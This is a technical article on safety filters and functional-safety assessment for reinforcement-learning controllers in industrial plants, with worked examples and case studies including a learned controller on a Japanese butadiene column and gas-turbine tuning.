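The simplest way to use such a controller is to switch to it whenever the plant crosses a threshold. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) compares a filter of this kind, known as Simplex, with other methods. The policy in the example might propose no correction, and one uncorrected step from x = 9.09 leads to 10, so the switch has to act above 9.09. If the reading is one step old, the threshold falls to 8.26. Once engineers have set a threshold, the switch needs no forecast, and they can test the backup separately. However, the guarantee holds only if the threshold is set correctly, and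 the switch also overrides harmless actions, such as a proposed correction of 0.9 at x = 9.3.

The filters treat the same proposal, 0.2 at x = 9.5, quite differently.

| Filter | Correction applied | Next x | What engineers must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 0.20 | 10.25 | Actuator limits |
| Projection onto x ≤ 10 | 0.45 | 10.00 | Plant model, full safe set |
| Barrier function, α = 0.2 | 0.85 | 9.60 | Plant model, valid h |
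| Predictive shield | 1.00 | 9.45 | Plant model, backup, small safe region |
| Threshold switch | 1.00 | 9.45 | Tested backup, safe threshold |

Of the filters that keep x at or below 10, projection interferes least, but it also leaves the plant exactly at its limit.

### A real engine with measured limits

Among these methods, the one with the best hardware test uses no plant equations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025) trained a policy directly on a half-litre single-cylinder research engine. The engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air until it ignites by itself (HCCI). Exhaust gas left from one cycle affects the next, so a bad action can cause a misfire or a pressure rise steep enough to damage the engine. In every cycle, the policy sets how long the valves trap exhaust gas and how long two injectors deliver gasoline and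 ethanol.

Nobody knew the limits in advance, so the researchers measured them first. A program started from a safe setting and moved outward in fixed directions until the pressure rose faster than 5 bar per degree of crank rotation, or the load fell more than 0.3 bar below its target, a sign of misfiring. It kept separate limits for different combustion conditions and averaged repeated measurements, because the same setting does not always give the same result. The measurements took 68,000 cycles, about an hour and a half at 1,500 revolutions a minute.

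The filter then estimates how far the policy may move from the safe starting point. It takes a weighted average of the limits measured in the nearest directions and adds a tolerance:

R_safe = 0.15 + Σ w · R_limit

A limit gets more weight if its direction is closer to the proposed one or if it is based on more measurements. If two neighbouring limits are 0.6 and 0.8 on the normalised scale, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, their weighted average is 0.65 and R_safe is 0.80. The filter would shorten a proposed move of 1.0 to 0.80 in the same direction. It also subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the overshoot.

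For one load setting and one group of combustion conditions, the share of proposals outside the limits fell as training went on.

| Training cycles | Proposals that the filter replaced |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 88.5% |
| 12,500 | 53.2% |
| 27,000 | 12.9% |

The policy tracked the load to within about 0.14 bar, an accuracy comparable to that of neural-network controllers in earlier research. Small violations of the pressure limit still occurred, especially in the first 1,000 cycles. Bedei and colleagues attribute them mainly to random variation between cycles and to the tolerance, which deliberately lets the policy find the boundary itself. They consider the violations acceptable because they had set the limits conservatively.

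The filter also serves as the fallback when the policy's answer comes too late. This happens in fewer than one cycle in 1,000, because the policy runs on a small computer that cannot guarantee an answer in time. The filter runs on a separate real-time computer.

This approach uses measurements instead of a plant model, but the program found the limits by crossing them. A research engine can survive a misfire and a pressure rise that is slightly too steep. For a large gas turbine, engineers would have to set the measured limit well below the level that causes damage and hope that nothing abrupt happens between the two levels.

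### Corrections for a simulated reactor

Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, tried to improve policies learned from records. As in the HOFLON tests, they used a simulated polymer reactor and records from PI controllers with random settings. This reactor overheats uncontrollably at about 365 K. The records hold 100 runs for each of three tasks: startup and product grade changes in each direction.

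They trained a neural network to predict a cost c, the polymer concentration error plus the temperature error. At every step, the program shifts the policy's action a in the direction that lowers the predicted cost:

a ← a − η · ∂c/∂a

The network's predicted cost is a *convex*, or bowl-shaped, function of the action, so the program cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. In the scores below, 0 is the worst recorded run and 100 is the best.

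| Controller | Start-up | Grade down | Grade up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the records | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

Correction greatly improved the weak policy but made little difference to the strong one, except to raise its worst start-up score from 72.7 to 81.1.

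The convex network predicted costs less accurately than an ordinary network on the grade-up task, with an average error of 2.20 against 0.47, but it led to better control. The two networks often gave opposite directions for changing the coolant temperature, and the convex network's direction was more useful. Prediction accuracy on recorded data was therefore a poor guide to choosing a corrector.

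Durkin and colleagues' method, which they call a safety layer, judges corrections by a cost that measures distance from the target. It does not check any limit. A correction that reduces the concentration error by 5 and raises the temperature error by 4 therefore counts as an improvement, even if the reactor is already too hot. Corrected behaviour cloning also overshot its targets more. The method improves control but does not guarantee that the reactor stays below 365 K.

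### Letting the policy choose only recipe settings

Engineers can also restrict what a policy can propose. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) kept the fixed recipe that an operator might use for a batch reactor and let the policy fill in its 14 numbers. These include how fast to increase the feed, when to stop it, which temperature to hold and how strongly the PID loops should react. The policy chooses the numbers for each phase based on the reactor's state at that point.

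In 50 simulated batches, the recipe policies never broke a constraint, and they finished more than an hour sooner on average than the same recipe with fixed settings. The researchers also trained 288 policies that controlled the feed and cooling directly, but only 58 of them finished all 50 batches, and only two of those 58 broke constraints in less than 5 percent of states. The better of these two broke a constraint in 1.54 percent of states and was slower than the fixed recipe.

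Brandner and Lucia argue that the recipe and the PID loops should be safe within a range of settings that experts have approved. That depends on whether the experts checked the 14 settings in combination, because settings that are each safe alone may be dangerous together. Fifty batches without a violation are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent. The recipe's structure helps training a great deal, but a plant would still need a way to stop a batch that goes wrong.

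### How filters fail

*Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives two rules from the early work on safety filters. A filter must be correct by its own definition of safety, and it must interfere as little as possible. A filter that meets both rules can still fail to protect the plant if its definition of safety is based on a wrong model.

Suppose x in the example really grows by 15 percent a step, not 10. This modest error in the growth rate removes a third of the safe set, which now ends at 6.67 instead of 10. The filter still allows states between those values, but the plant cannot recover from them. At 9.5 the filter applies a correction of 0.45 and predicts a next state of 10. The plant actually goes to about 10.5, and even with the full correction it then rises to 11.0. The filter gives no alarm until its prediction fails.

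The *safe control architecture via model predictive control* blocks inputs that would make a violation inevitable, but its model doesn't account for errors, so it can block or allow the wrong inputs. A robust version adds a margin by using *tube MPC*, which plans for a band of possible paths around the predicted one and keeps the whole band within the limits. A wider band leaves the policy less freedom to choose inputs.

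The proof in *SAFTER* (2026) is exact, but it applies only to the filter's own model of the plant and covers the backup's path only at selected future moments. In a combustor whose pressure oscillates several hundred times a second, a peak could fall between two of those moments.

A filter with correct equations can still be wrong if a state is unmeasured. In the polymer reactor of Durkin and colleagues, the temperature at which the reaction runs away depends on the amounts of monomer and initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The policy does not observe the amount of initiator. A filter with the same measurements would have to treat two reactors at 360 K alike, even if only one was close to running away. It could assume the worst possible amount of initiator, but would then usually keep the reactor cooler than necessary.

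Sometimes no acceptable action is left, because a disturbance has already pushed the plant outside the safe set or because two limits conflict. If preventing humming requires a pilot fuel share of at least 22 percent and the NOx limit allows at most 20, the filter cannot satisfy both. Engineers have to decide beforehand which limit to relax. In this case it should be the NOx limit, since humming can destroy the combustor.

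Filters that plan ahead can also fall back on an earlier plan. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a filter that approves an action only together with a plan leading to a safe region. If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, even because the solver ran out of time, it follows the rest of the old one until the plant reaches the region or it finds a new plan. But the old plan is based on the assumption that the plant has followed the model so far, and a departure from the model may be why the filter found no new plan.

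A filter can also wear out the equipment it protects. Suppose the policy in the example always proposes no correction, and a switch brings in a backup that always applies the full correction. Starting from 9.5, the backup runs for seven steps until x drops below 9.09. The policy then runs for one step, which raises x to 9.93, and the backup takes over for another 27 steps. Each change of controller moves the valve from one end stop to the other. Setting a lower threshold for returning control to the policy makes this *chattering* rarer, but keeps the policy switched off for longer.

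Projection avoids the large swings, but with the same policy it lets x rise to exactly 10 and then holds it there with the full correction. The plant stays within its limit but has nothing in reserve for the next disturbance. The barrier function only delays this, because the remaining margin shrinks by 20 percent at each step. *Predictive stability filters for nonlinear dynamical systems affected by disturbances* (Didier, Zanelli and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a condition that forces the plant to settle at its target as well as respect its limits.

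Finally, a policy may come to depend on its filter. At x = 9.5, projection turns every proposal between 0 and 0.45 into 0.45, so they all earn the same reward and training does not favor the safe one. If someone later disables the filter, the plant receives whatever the policy proposes. Bedei and colleagues' penalty counters this, but about one proposal in eight still needed replacing after 27,000 cycles. Engineers can measure the dependence by running the policy in a simulator with the filter off, a comparison that *SAFTER* includes.

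Training code must also distinguish the proposed action from the applied one. *SAFTER* learns values from the applied action, because that is the action that affected the plant. For policies that sample actions at random, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) shows that the policy update needs the action before projection. Another option is to build the filter into the policy instead of treating it as part of the plant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that this can match or beat the other approach across a range of tasks, once both have suitable improvements.

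### Would model predictive control be enough?

A filter that forecasts the plant needs a good model. An engineer with such a model could instead use it for MPC, which would choose the best action within the limits. The learned policy would then seem to add only risk. The recipe study supports this objection, since MPC with an exact model finished batches faster than any of the learned recipes.

One reply is that a filter can work with a much cruder model. If x grows by somewhere between 5 and 10 percent a step, a filter can assume growth of 10 percent, which keeps the plant safe over the whole range, and interfere only near the limit. MPC with the same assumption would be safe too, but it would mispredict the plant's response at every step, including the many where safety is not at stake. A policy that learns from the plant's actual responses could do better on those steps.

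Computing time is another reason to consider alternatives to MPC. Brandner and Lucia note that model errors can badly hurt MPC's performance, while a model detailed enough to avoid them may take too long to solve. Mamedov, Reiter and colleagues trained a network to imitate MPC for flexible robots and passed its output through a predictive safety filter. This cut computing time considerably with a slight loss in performance, though they still needed MPC to generate the training examples.

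Bedei and colleagues say that the main difficulty with MPC for HCCI engines is finding an accurate model that is also fast enough. *Nonlinear Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Generative Uncertainty* (2026) applies MPC to such an engine in simulation, using the same model to make predictions and to simulate the engine. This is a reasonable first test, but it leaves out the model error that matters most on a real engine. The learned controller ran on a real engine, but was not compared with MPC there. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Control*, Bedei, McBain and colleagues (2025) combine MPC with reinforcement learning for a hydrogen-diesel engine, because MPC is better at keeping within limits and reinforcement learning is better at adapting to change.

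The objection holds for plants with an accurate model that a computer can solve in time. MPC should be the default for these plants, and a learned controller with a filter should replace it only if it performs better using the same model. The reply holds where engineers know the limits well but not the best way to operate within them, as with a reactor that must stay below a known temperature. Combustor humming fits neither case because engineers cannot predict the limit itself.

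## What plants running under learned controllers have shown

Since 2022, a policy trained by reinforcement learning has controlled two key valves of a distillation column in closed loop at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Engineers knew the column's limits but had not managed to automate those valves before. The public record of this case is unusually detailed, but nearly all of it comes from the plant's owner and from Yokogawa, the control-system company that supplied the policy.

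### Two valves on a butadiene column

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons that boil at similar temperatures. It belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials. Waste heat and steam heat the column. Operators used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. A fluctuating level can spoil the product, and rain or snow can upset the column by suddenly cooling the air around it.

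Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recall trying to automate the valves with the DCS and with advanced process control (APC), which includes MPC, but neither worked. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, from September 2026, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials says his team looked for a process that still needed frequent operator action and did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, and Sakura was speaking at Yokogawa's user conference.

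The learning algorithm is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed it in 2018 to learn from a limited number of trials. According to Yokogawa (2022), they tried it in 2019 on a training rig with three water tanks and in 2020 on a simulated chemical plant. The column project then ran from August 2020 to February 2022, with a Japanese government subsidy for industrial safety. The policy gained control in four stages:

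1. Engineers built a dynamic simulator of the column from design information and plant data, and trained the policy on it.
2. They compared the policy's proposals with past records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data. They checked that control was stable and the product within specification, and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with the proposed moves. If the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving unclear, they went back to training.
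3. For six months, operators reviewed the proposed valve settings and typed those they accepted into the DCS.
4. The policy then took over the valves in closed loop.

The six months of manual entry tested the policy on the real column, with its real delays and sensor errors, while an operator could still refuse a bad move. But when an operator refused a move, nobody could see what it would have done. In closed loop, the policy has to handle the results of all its moves, including those an operator would have rejected. Manual entry also depends on the column being slow. An operator can review a valve setting every 15 minutes, but the blade pitch of a wind turbine changes too quickly for that kind of review.

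In this design, the policy sets valve positions directly instead of setpoints for PID loops, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms, interlocks and safety systems stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off and return to ordinary DCS operation. The companies also planned how to respond if the policy malfunctioned.

### 840 hours, then more than four years

The policy controlled the valves continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. At their previous pace, operators would have made about 3,400 rounds of adjustments in that time.

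One of the plant staff told Yokogawa that operators phoned him several times during those 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The engineering review and six months of advice had evidently not made all its behaviour familiar, so the unbroken run depended partly on staff being willing to let the policy continue. They were right to do so in this case, and they now say that operators can learn from its moves. At another plant, the same willingness could delay a necessary takeover by the operators.

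The trial took place in winter, but operation over the following year also tested the policy in summer heat. Yokogawa (2023) reports that levels stayed stable and product quality stayed good while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. By September 2026, it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and Sakura attributes no problems during that time to the model.

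The best-known result is a 40 percent cut in steam compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 release, this figure covers only the steam previously used to hold the liquid level. If that was a quarter of the column's steam, for example, the total saving would be 10 percent. Later accounts, including Control Global's, omit this limit.

The two companies' accounts also differ on how well the policy coped with changes to the plant. The 2023 release lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The interview article describes a new version, with "even higher stability", that started in April 2022 after the shutdown. Yokogawa had revised it using data from the 35-day run. Perhaps the old version could have continued and the companies replaced it because they had a better one, but the four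 years of operation do not show that the policy from the first trial could have run unchanged throughout. At the time of the interview, staff were building another version to hold the level within about 2 percent of its target instead of 5.

Replacing a policy is normal maintenance, and the old version remains available if the new one performs poorly. But each new version is a different controller, so its predecessor's years of good operation are evidence about the method and the safeguards, and only indirectly about the new policy.

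### From a single column to a standard product

On 28 October 2025, Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced that they had commissioned several learned controllers at a large gas facility in Fadhili, Saudi Arabia. The controllers run a unit that removes acid gases such as hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. A liquid called an amine absorbs these gases, and steam then heats the amine to drive them out so that the plant can reuse it.

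First measurements at Fadhili showed 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less electricity, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026). These figures need confirmation, because they predate the detailed evaluation and Le Fil IA is a French news site whose articles AI programs write and publish without prior human review. If they hold up, they will come from a harder test than Yokkaichi, because several controllers have to work together at Fadhili. Each one changes the conditions that the others respond to, so controllers that behave well separately can disturb one another.

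In November 2026, Yokogawa added this kind of control to CENTUM, its distributed control system. *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release of 17 November, announces a version with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November. Yokogawa had sold FKDPP since February 2023 as a service for edge controllers, which are small computers installed near the equipment. In the new version, according to Le Fil IA, an "AI control block" runs in the same field controller as the PID loops, and operators monitor it from their usual screens. A separate function estimates quantities such as product concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows, and displays how much each measurement contributed to the estimate.

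Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so many plants could now add a learned controller without a separate integration project. They would still need a simulator and someone to review the policy. At Yokkaichi, the whole process took 18 months, including six months in which staff typed in the policy's recommendations by hand. The Yokkaichi record is weaker evidence for a customer who buys the function and shortens that process.

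Le Fil IA also reports that the EU's AI Act classes safety components in gas, water, heating and electricity supply as high-risk, but not those in chemical plants or refineries. Software that only optimises or automates a process does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Whether a block that moves valves counts as one will therefore depend on each site's risk analysis.

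### Tuning gas turbines

Siemens Energy had put reinforcement learning into gas turbine control before the Yokkaichi trial began. Its product adds to the turbine's existing control system and makes its adjustments in closed loop. Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner*, the product page, describes two functions:

- The stability and emissions function uses a learned policy to adjust how the burners divide the fuel, along with the outlet temperature control. It aims to keep both emissions and humming low as load, weather and gas composition change. Without it, technicians usually have to retune the turbine for the seasons.
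- The performance function recovers power lost to ageing. It uses a physical model, a "digital twin", to calculate the turbine inlet temperature.

The performance function works because a worn turbine takes less energy out of the gas. Suppose gas enters a new turbine at 1,500 K and leaves at 850 K, and wear raises the outlet temperature to 860 K for the same inlet temperature. A controller that still holds the outlet at 850 K has to burn less fuel. If the two temperatures rise and fall in proportion, the inlet temperature drops to about 1,483 K and the turbine loses power. With a calculated inlet temperature, the control system can restore the original 1,500 K, but if the calculated value is too low, it will over-fire the turbine.

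The system was first installed on five turbines at a power and desalination station in Jebel Ali, Dubai, in a project that began in November 2017. In Power Progress' *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines*, Mirko Düsel, a senior vice president at Siemens Energy, reports that each turbine gained up to 3.5 megawatts and that NOx fell by as much as 10 percent. These maximums may not have occurred together. The extra power should not be credited to reinforcement learning, because it comes from the performance module, which uses the physical model to raise the firing temperature.

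According to the product page, the system lowers NOx by about 10 percent. Neither account gives the settings used for comparison, so the figure is hard to interpret. If technicians had last tuned the comparison turbine in another season, part of the improvement may come from continuous tuning, which a conventional program could also do. Düsel says the learned strategies are better than other model-based products on the market, but he gives no measurements to support this. He also doesn't report operating hours or how often operators switched the system off.

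Düsel explains that Siemens Energy needed a new learning method because a turbine would have had to run for around 100 years to provide the amount of data that reinforcement learning generally used at the time. A fleet of 50 similar turbines would record that much in two years, but the records would help only if the fuel settings varied enough. Siemens Energy instead developed methods that learn from far less data. The team tested the tuner at the company's Berlin turbine plant before putting it into service.

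Coal-fired power stations have also used learned policies to advise operators. *DeepThermal* (2021) describes a system that learns combustion settings from plant records. Four large stations in China installed it, and the researchers ran experiments at all four. At the Nanning station, an operator referred to its output when adjusting the combustion. This resembles the third stage at Yokkaichi, except that here it was the working system. Advisory use is safer than closed-loop control as long as operators question the advice. It also makes good results harder to attribute to the policy, because operators may have rejected its worst suggestions.

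### Wind turbines

The evidence for reinforcement learning on wind turbines still comes mostly from simulation. The 2025 study *Reinforcement Learning Increases Wind Farm Power Production* is typical of the better results. Its learned controller, which responds to the changing flow, raised a simulated farm's output by 4.30 percent, compared with 2.19 percent for the best fixed yaw angles. The method in *Noise Steering*, from October 2026, was also tested only in simulation.

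Physical experiments have used small models. Corban, Fernex and colleagues tried to limit dynamic stall on a reduced-scale turbine in a water channel (*Reinforcement learning for real-time flow control of vertical axis wind turbines*, 2023). In dynamic stall, the flow breaks away from a moving blade, which reduces power and shortens the blade's life. The wind tunnel test in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (September 2026) replayed wind directions recorded in the field. As far as its researchers know, the study is the first experimental test of a wind farm controller learned only from recorded data.

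A wind tunnel test is much more realistic than a simulation because it has real turbulence and real actuators. But it does not reproduce ice on the blades, a worn yaw drive or a wind vane that has slipped by a few degrees.

In *Results of a wind farm wide control strategy*, Torner, Clerc and Warnock describe a yaw control product that the energy company RES installed on a commercial wind farm with 21 turbines. The product combines corrections for misaligned turbines with wake steering, and they do not describe it as reinforcement learning. They say very little information about trials on commercial farms is public.

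The target was 1 percent more energy a year, and a gain that small is hard to verify. A turbine would gain as much from 0.33 percent more wind, or about 0.03 m/s in a 10 m/s wind, so in a comparison of one year with the next, a slightly windier year could easily look like better control. Switching the new method on and off at short intervals is a much fairer test because both settings then run in similar winds. A learned controller on a real farm would need to be tested the same way.

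### A controller that did worse on the real plant

The published accounts of Yokkaichi and the GT Auto Tuner do not describe any failed policies. The best quantified account of a setback is *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, the May 2026 study at a research factory. It compared a learned controller with a rule-based one, first for 90 days in a calibrated simulator and then for three days on the real energy system.

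| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Real plant, rules | Real plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Deviation in supply (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |

The learned controller outperformed the rules on all three measures in simulation but did worse on all three in the real system. Three days are too few to tell whether the controller caused the cost difference of 0.3 cents, since a change in the weather or in the factory's demand could explain it. The supply deviation is harder to explain this way, because it was more than three times as large under the learned controller as under the rules.

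Some of the controller's odd behaviour on the real system had already appeared in the simulator. In both, it kept the energy storage active all the time, switched often between charging and discharging, and never used the second of two combined heat and power units. The engineers at Yokkaichi sent a policy back for training if they could not explain its behaviour, and a similar review might have caught these problems before the real trial. It might not have revealed the poor temperature control, which did not appear in the simulation.

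The scarcity of reported incidents is weak evidence of how often learned controllers fail. Researchers at a test factory can publish a disappointing result for other engineers to learn from, but a company that stops a trial at a commercial plant has little reason to announce it, and a supplier has even less. If ten plants had tried learned control and nine had quietly gone back to manual operation, the press releases about the tenth would look the same.

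### What made these deployments possible

The industrial systems that run in closed loop perform narrow tasks. The Yokkaichi policy moves two valves, and the GT Auto Tuner's policy fine-tunes a turbine that already has a complete control system. Neither policy starts the plant, shuts it down or handles emergencies. The narrow scope makes a policy easier to review and limits the actions engineers have to guard against. It also means that success on one column is poor evidence that a policy could run a whole refinery.

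Each also has a fallback. For a gas turbine, this is another automatic controller, whose performance does not depend on practice. At Yokkaichi, it is the operators' skill at adjusting two valves by hand. After more than four years of automatic operation, some operators may rarely have done this, and new ones may never have. The lighter workload is a benefit, as ENEOS Materials says, but operators would need regular practice in manual control to keep the fallback as good as it was in 2022.

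Manual control is also the only published comparison for the steam saving. This was a reasonable baseline for the plant's owner, since the plant had been using manual control. Yokogawa argues that APC handles some conditions badly, including rapid vaporisation and large changes in raw material, and the staff's failed attempts at Yokkaichi support this. However, the project produced a dynamic simulator of the column, which the earlier attempts may not have had, and engineers could have used it to design a new model predictive controller for the two valves. Without a trial of that controller, it is unclear how much of the 40 percent saving required reinforcement learning and how much came from automating the valves well.

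## Showing that a learned controller is safe enough

ENEOS Materials has run its learned controller for more than four years, and its staff attribute no problems to the controller. An engineer who wants a similar controller on a gas turbine has to decide how much this record proves and what other evidence to ask for. Plant engineers already make such decisions using a discipline called *functional safety*. They identify what could go wrong in a particular plant, then work out how reliable each protective device has to be.

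### Hazards, safety functions and integrity levels

The general standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. The work begins with a *hazard analysis*, in which a team asks how each intended action of the equipment could go wrong. The team uses guide words to keep the questions systematic. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists "reverse", "late" and "other than" among them. For a combustor's pilot fuel, "reverse" covers a policy that cuts the fuel when the flame needs more, and "late" covers a correct increase that arrives after humming has grown. The team then estimates how often each hazard would cause harm and how serious the harm would be, and compares the result with a tolerable risk. The company or its regulator has to choose the tolerable risk because IEC 61508 does not give a number.

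If the risk is too high, engineers add a *safety function*, which is meant to bring the plant to a safe state, or keep it in one, when a specific hazardous event occurs. One example is cutting the fuel when a turbine overspeeds. The definition comes from IEC 61508, and ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) repeats it.

A *safety integrity level* (SIL) is a rating of how reliable a safety function must be, and the scale used depends on how often the function is needed. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, a function in low-demand mode is needed no more than once a year, and engineers rate it by its chance of failing when it is needed. They rate a function that acts more often, or continuously, by its failures per hour.

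| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |

A fourth level is ten times stricter again.

Much of a trip's chance of failing comes from faults that nobody notices until the trip has to act. If such a fault arises on average once in 100 years and technicians test the trip once a year, the fault stays hidden for about half a year. The chance that the trip is out of order at any given moment is then 0.01 · 0.5 = 0.005, which is within the SIL 2 range.

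This figure is valid only if the trip is independent of whatever causes the emergency. Suppose the controller and the trip share a temperature sensor, and one emergency in ten starts because that sensor sticks at a low reading. The controller adds fuel, and the trip does not react because it gets the same low reading. The trip's overall chance of failure is then 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.005 = 0.1045, about 21 times the calculated 0.005. For this reason, engineers give the safety system its own sensors, logic and valves. HSE also counts the utilities a safety function needs, such as its power supply, as part of the safety system.

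Independence also limits how much protection engineers can credit to the ordinary control system. Kenexis, a consultancy, explains that under IEC 61511 this system can be credited with reducing a risk by at most a factor of ten. The same limit would apply to a safety filter that runs inside the distributed control system (DCS), however good its mathematics. Kenexis also warns that a DCS with a second controller on hot standby does not count as redundant. Two copies of a learned policy are not redundant either, because they make the same mistake at the same moment.

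### Two claims that need different evidence

A company can claim that its policy will not command anything dangerous, or that the plant is safe whatever the policy commands because other equipment prevents harm.

Evidence for the first claim has to come from the policy's behaviour in every condition the plant may meet. The second claim depends on trips and hard limits, which engineers can test without understanding the neural network, and it can still hold if the policy changes. The Yokkaichi column was partly protected in this way, since its alarms and interlocks stayed active under the learned controller.

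The second claim is the better basis for a safety argument. But it is rarely literally true, because how much protection a trip gives depends partly on the controller it protects against.

### How a policy can erode safety without touching the safety system

A *demand* is an event in which the trip has to act. For a trip in low-demand mode,

harm per year = demands per year × chance that the trip fails

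If a trip has a 0.005 chance of failing on demand and is needed once every ten years, harm occurs 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. If a new control policy raises demands to one a year, harm occurs 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years, even though the trip is as reliable as before and still passes its yearly test. To restore the original harm rate, the company would need a trip with a failure chance of 0.0005, which would move it from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

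Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which quotes IEC material, explains that engineers derive the required probability of failure from the demand rate and the rate of harm they can tolerate. An integrity level chosen for the old controller may therefore be too low for the new one if the new one raises the demand rate.

A small change of setpoint can be enough to raise demands tenfold. Suppose a temperature fluctuates around its setpoint in a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the trip acts m degrees above the setpoint. The number of trips per year is then about

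N · exp(−m² / 2s²)

where N is the number of times a year that the temperature rises through its setpoint. With N = 300, s = 5 and m = 20, the trip acts 0.1 times a year. If the policy learns that running 3 degrees hotter saves fuel, m falls to 17 and the trip acts 0.93 times a year.

By the same formula, a learned controller that steadies the temperature enough to cut s from 5 to 4 can run 4 degrees hotter, closer to the limit, with the same 0.1 trips a year. If the setpoint stays the same, the steadier temperature reduces demands instead. Real temperatures seldom follow a bell curve so far from the average, so these numbers illustrate how sensitive the demand rate is and are not a forecast.

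IEC 61508 limits how low a demand rate companies can assume. Unless they also build the ordinary control system to the standard, they cannot claim fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour for it, or about 0.09 a year. The 0.1 in the example is therefore already close to the lowest rate they can claim, whether the controller is a PID loop or a neural network.

A new policy can also make a trip too slow. In the earlier example, the plant's state x grows by 10 percent a step, less a correction between 0 and 1 that the controller chooses, and the plant cannot recover once x exceeds 10. Suppose a trip detects when x reaches 9 and applies the full correction two steps later. The old controller always applied a correction of at least 0.5 in this region, so x would reach 9.84 at most before the trip took effect, and the plant would recover. A policy that applies no correction lets x reach 10.89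 in the same two steps, so the plant is lost even though the trip works as designed. To claim that the plant is safe whatever the policy does, engineers therefore have to test the trip against the worst command the policy can send, even if the old controller never sent it.

### What failure-free hours prove

If failures occur at random with a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is exp(−r · T). This chance falls to 5 percent when r · T is about 3. After T hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below

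3 / T

The 840 hours of the first Yokkaichi run give an upper bound of 0.0036 failures an hour, which is compatible with one failure every 12 days. Four years give a bound of about 0.00009, or one failure every 16 months. SIL 1, the lowest level for continuous operation, requires fewer than 0.00001 failures an hour. Showing that a controller meets this limit takes 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 54 years.

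These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. The companies at Yokkaichi also had other reasons for confidence, such as the simulator tests and six months of operator review. But the operating record alone cannot show that the policy is reliable enough to be a plant's only protection, and a trial long enough to show this would take too long to be useful.

The calculation also depends on three assumptions that favour the policy. The first is that past hours are a fair sample of future hours, but four years of ordinary weather and raw material contain little information about a condition that occurs once in ten years. The second is that someone would notice every failure, but an operator or a PID loop may correct a bad command before anyone records it. The third is that the plant and the policy stay the same throughout, but Yokogawa had replaced the first Yokkaichi policy by April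 2022.

A fleet collects operating hours faster, with fifty turbines passing 34 turbine-years in about eight months. Their hours can be pooled only if all the turbines run the same policy in similar conditions, and eight months do not cover a full year of seasons. A shared weakness, such as a bad response to an unusual gas supply, could also go undetected on all fifty and then appear on many in the same week.

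Simulated hours are even easier to accumulate, but they bound the failure rate only on the simulated plant. At the research factory described earlier, the controller performed well for 90 days in a calibrated simulator but poorly for three days on the real energy system.

Operating hours also matter for the second claim, because the demand rate is an estimate. A year without a trip is consistent with a rate of up to three demands a year. Showing that a new policy causes fewer than 0.1 demands a year would take 30 trip-free years.

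### What the functional safety standards say about AI

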